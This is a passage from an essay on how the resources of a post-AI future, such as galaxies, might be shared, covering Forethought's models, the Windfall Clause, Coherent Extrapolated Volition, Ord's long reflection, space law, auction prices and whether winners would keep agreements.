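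Forethought also treats power-holders as a random sample of everyone alive, but people who seize power together are likely to share a background and an outlook. If 10,000 of them fell into 100 groups, each made up of people who thought alike, they would be only about as likely to include a bodhisattva as 100 random people. Ambitious people may also have worse values than average. If bodhisattvas were ten times rarer among them, a group would need to be about ten times as large to have the same chance of including one.

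The models leave out fairness. A million power-holders would be one person in 8,000, and the models don't count it as a loss that the other 7,999 have no say. They also treat a million people who won elections the same as a million who staged a coup. Forethought acknowledges both omissions, along with the tendency of power grabs to select bad people, and therefore guesses that the best number of power-holders is higher than its range.

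## Proposals to divide the resources in advance

People who don't yet know who will win control of the cosmic endowment might agree to share it, for much the same reason that they insure their houses. Someone who already controlled it would have little selfish reason to share it with thousands of others.

### A sure share or a chance of everything

An equal division of Ord's 20 billion galaxies would give you 2.5. If you could exchange that share for a 0.1 per cent chance of owning all 20 billion, and would get a single star system if you lost, the gamble would give you 20 million galaxies on average, or 8 million times your equal share.

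Whether to accept depends on what you want. The table scores the choice for three people. The linear person gets one point per galaxy. The logarithmic person gets one point for each tenfold increase in the number of stars he owns. The total is 10^22 stars, the middle of Ord's range. The easily satisfied person reaches his maximum of 100 points with one star system.

| Wants | Sure share | Gamble, on average |
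|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.5 | 20 million |
| Logarithmic | 12.1 | 0.02 |
| Fully satisfied by one star system | 100 | 100 |

The linear person gambles. The logarithmic person takes the sure share, and would give it up only for at least a 55 per cent chance of winning. The easily satisfied person doesn't mind which he gets, because he has everything he wants even if he loses. If losers got nothing, his gamble would be worth only 0.1 points and he would take the sure share. So easily satisfied wants are a reason to share only if losing would leave people short of something they want.

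The gamble also offers much better odds than most people have. At most 1,000 people can each have a 0.1 per cent chance of owning everything. If all 8 billion people had an equal chance, each chance would be worth 2.5 galaxies on average, and even someone with linear wants would gain nothing by gambling. Most people's real chance is surely lower, so nearly everyone would gain from an equal division. Front-runners with linear wants are the most likely to refuse, and an agreement would be worth little without them.

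Front-runners might still accept an unequal division. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), argues that a country leading the AI race should much prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent chance of all of it. A leader who values every extra unit of resources equally would be indifferent between the two. But if racing carried a 10 per cent risk of ruining everything for everyone, the gamble's expected value would fall to 72 per cent of the pie, and even that leader should accept any larger guaranteed share.

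### Criteria for a bargain

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) made the insurance argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They think it applies to power as well as wealth. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

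One of several proposed criteria for judging any plan is universal benefit, which means that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives, and anyone else it might harm, should get a share. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could die if a project to build it went wrong, so it is only fair that she gain if it goes well.

Another proposal, "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity, is that winners should spend at least a tiny fraction of their resources on values that limited resources can fully satisfy and that few people oppose except because of the cost. For example, giving everyone alive in 2018 an annual income of $40,000 would have cost nearly four times the world's output. If the economy grew 75-fold, it would cost 5 per cent of output. If a state were extremely rich, whether it gave nothing or 0.1 per cent could matter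 far more than whether it gave 1 or 10 per cent.

Agreeing in advance to give others a tiny fraction of the resources would protect ordinary people while taking little from the winner. It would do much less for a total utilitarian, who couldn't be satisfied with so small a share. It also wouldn't help people who want sinners tortured forever, since others object to that for reasons besides the resources it would use.

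Bostrom and colleagues also want continuity, so that institutions survive the transition and wealth and power aren't needlessly concentrated or transferred. But they offer criteria rather than a plan, and leave open who would decide on the division and what would make a winner comply. One reader, in *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, couldn't tell how many of the important criteria Bostrom and colleagues thought they had found.

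### A company's promise to give away a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) makes a more definite proposal, that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if these ever become enormous, meaning at least about 1 per cent of world output. In a talk of the same name, O'Keefe traced the idea to Bostrom's principle that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. The rates below are illustrative and work like tax brackets.

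| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose that world output is $268 trillion in 2060 and a company makes a profit of $5 trillion. It would give away nothing from the first $268 billion, about $24 billion (1 per cent) of the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion (20 per cent) of the rest. The total would be $488 billion, or just under 10 per cent of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20 per cent bracket. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. Even if all of that were profit, the company would owe nothing, because 0.1 per cent of world output was already $81 billion in 2017.

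Companies might sign because the promise costs them little at first and could earn them goodwill from employees, customers and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the expected cost was about $650 million, compared with the $447 million that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. If the company instead had a 50 per cent chance of owing the same amount every year starting in five years, the expected cost under the same formula would be about $1.4 trillion. Companies therefore have to sign while a windfall still looks remote.

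The company decides whether to sign, and a separate body then distributes the money for the benefit of humanity in general. The recipients' values affect how that body spends its share, but the owners still choose what the AI does. Even if the company paid in shares, the shares would carry no votes. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this objection and say they are concerned with who benefits from advanced AI, not who controls it. This scope leaves out most of the problem for anyone worried about how the other 90 per cent is used.

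A company may also find it hard to give a windfall away. Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits while the atomic bomb was in development. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the company's profits.

### What humanity would want on reflection

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, made the much more ambitious proposal that the first extremely powerful AI should predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would then act on that prediction instead of on anyone's present instructions.

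In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred lacks only one fact, so it is easy to say that he really wants box B. But if Fred wants to kill Steve and also hopes to become a person who doesn't hate anyone, the AI would have to predict how his character would develop to work out what he would want as that person.

"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's predicted wishes agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, and the AI would need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Yudkowsky says in the essay that, two days after writing these rules, he decided they were too restrictive as a starting point. He had come to see the prediction as a first step, which might be replaced by a constitution or a different kind of AI if humanity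 would want that on reflection.

Everyone alive would count, and the programmers would get no larger vote than anyone else. Chimpanzees would be included only if humanity's predicted wishes favored it, and the same would presumably apply to digital minds.

Yudkowsky hoped this would leave people with no reason to fight over the AI. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist American who was building an AI. They couldn't expect him to follow the Qur'an, but they might persuade him to defer to a wiser humanity, which they would expect to choose Islam. To be consistent, they would have to follow the same advice themselves. The argument works only for people who fear they might be wrong. Nothing in the proposal would stop a programmer who wanted to own the world from building an AI that gave it to him.

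LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives two main objections to the idea, that such an AI would be extremely difficult to build and that human values may not converge. If two utilitarians could disagree on 20 or 50 questions after long reflection, eight billion people might agree on very little about how to use a galaxy. The AI could still prevent things nearly everyone would regret, but it might have no instructions for using most of the resources.

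A majority could also use its agreement to oppress a minority. Yudkowsky considered following each person's reflective wishes separately, but the programmers would then have to decide permanently how those wishes should interact. Another possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", one person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. But an American from 1800 might have rejected the America of 2000 because of interracial marriage, and a judge today could make a similar mistake.

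In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed a long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. People themselves would then take as long as they needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best, and would avoid irreversible choices in the meantime. Only the values that survived the debate would count. A thousand years of reflection would put only about 3,000 of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach out of reach.

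The difficulty is making everyone wait, because a single impatient group could launch probes and claim the galaxies while the others were still debating. An authority would have to be strong enough to stop every such group for centuries, and it could use that power to end the debate once the debate reached an answer it liked.

### Space law and commitments that expire

Forethought thinks that without new rules, a likely outcome is "seizers keepers", in which whichever country or company first seizes resources in space keeps them indefinitely. Seizing them could decide who dominates Earth long before anyone reaches another galaxy. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow every other country without using military force.

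Governments could ban such claims for now or require international approval for them. The restrictions could begin only when needed, for instance once the space economy reached 1 per cent of Earth's. Forethought also suggests adding a clause to new space laws or treaties that makes any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Hardly anyone would object today, because officials consider the question too remote to discuss seriously. By the time they change their minds, settlement may be only a few years away.

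Under this approach, governments decide how to divide the resources, and whoever they represent counts. MacAskill doesn't claim to know the right division. Equal shares for everyone alive would leave out future generations and digital minds. They would also give distant galaxies to many people who don't want them, though those people could trade them away.

Because nobody knows the right answer yet, Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, started with interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements began five years later, and these took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries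 to join the United States in the project.

But an agreement to share that expires after 20 years also frees the winner from sharing at that point. If the economy doubled every six months, it would by then be about a trillion times larger, and the winner might no longer need anyone's consent. A law could instead expire after a set amount of computation, so that it came up for renewal sooner if AI advanced quickly. What happens if nobody renews the law also matters. If a ban on claiming galaxies lapses, the strongest country can take them, whereas if permission to claim them lapses, everyone has to negotiate again.

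### What a galaxy might cost

Governments might instead auction the galaxies. The AI researcher Thomas Kwa estimated in 2026 that an average galaxy would sell for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. He got the upper figure by dividing the world's total assets, about $500 trillion, by 20 billion galaxies. At that price, someone with the world's average wealth of about $60,000 could buy roughly two and a half galaxies, as many as each person would get in an equal division, but most people own much less than that and could buy fewer.

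The lower figure depends on politics. If the galaxies sold for less than 1 per cent of the world's assets, or $250 each, Kwa expects that whoever held power perhaps 1,000 years later would call the auction unfair. They could reverse the sales or shoot down the owners' probes. The utilitarians who traded their share of the Milky Way for nearly every other galaxy would face the same danger, since later generations might not honour such a one-sided deal.

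Kwa isn't very confident in this estimate, which assumes that most people can invest in assets that grow as fast as the world economy. One reader doubted that anyone could keep a fixed share of the world's wealth for so long, because fortunes tend to pass to the people who manage them or to revolutionaries. If the prices are right, the 3,000 galaxies lost during a thousand years of reflection would be worth between $750,000 and $75 million.

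### Would the winner keep the agreement?

As of December 2026, no government or company appears to have adopted any of these proposals. O'Keefe and colleagues cited OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits as a precedent, but OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Its nonprofit foundation would still receive a large part of any windfall through its shares. The pledge by Anthropic's founders is revocable, and the White House accord covers controls and audits, not sharing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon and other celestial bodies as territory, but it is unclear what private companies may take, and the United States is very permissive about this.

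A promise to share would be hardest to enforce after the company or country that made it had won. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could win every lawsuit, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach and a good record of enforcement, and giving the recipients part ownership of the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures might work while courts can still give the company orders, but they would not work if its AI systems had replaced the police.

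AI could also make an agreement easier to enforce, because the parties could use the methods of lock-in to preserve it. But they would have to build and inspect the enforcing systems while each party was still strong enough to refuse a bad deal. If one party later gained sole control of the systems' training, it could retrain them to stop enforcing the agreement.

For these reasons, a share of control now seems to me much safer than a promise of money later. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan each supply something essential or nearly essential for making advanced chips. Forethought expects this to give them considerable bargaining power early in a period of very rapid AI progress. They could demand a say in how the leading country uses its AI, and cut off that country's supplies if it broke the agreement. The threat would work only until the leading country could make everything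 itself.

After that, whether the agreement held would depend largely on what the winner wanted. A winner who valued additional resources less and less might honour it even though nobody could force them to, while one who valued each additional unit as much as the last would be the most likely to break it.
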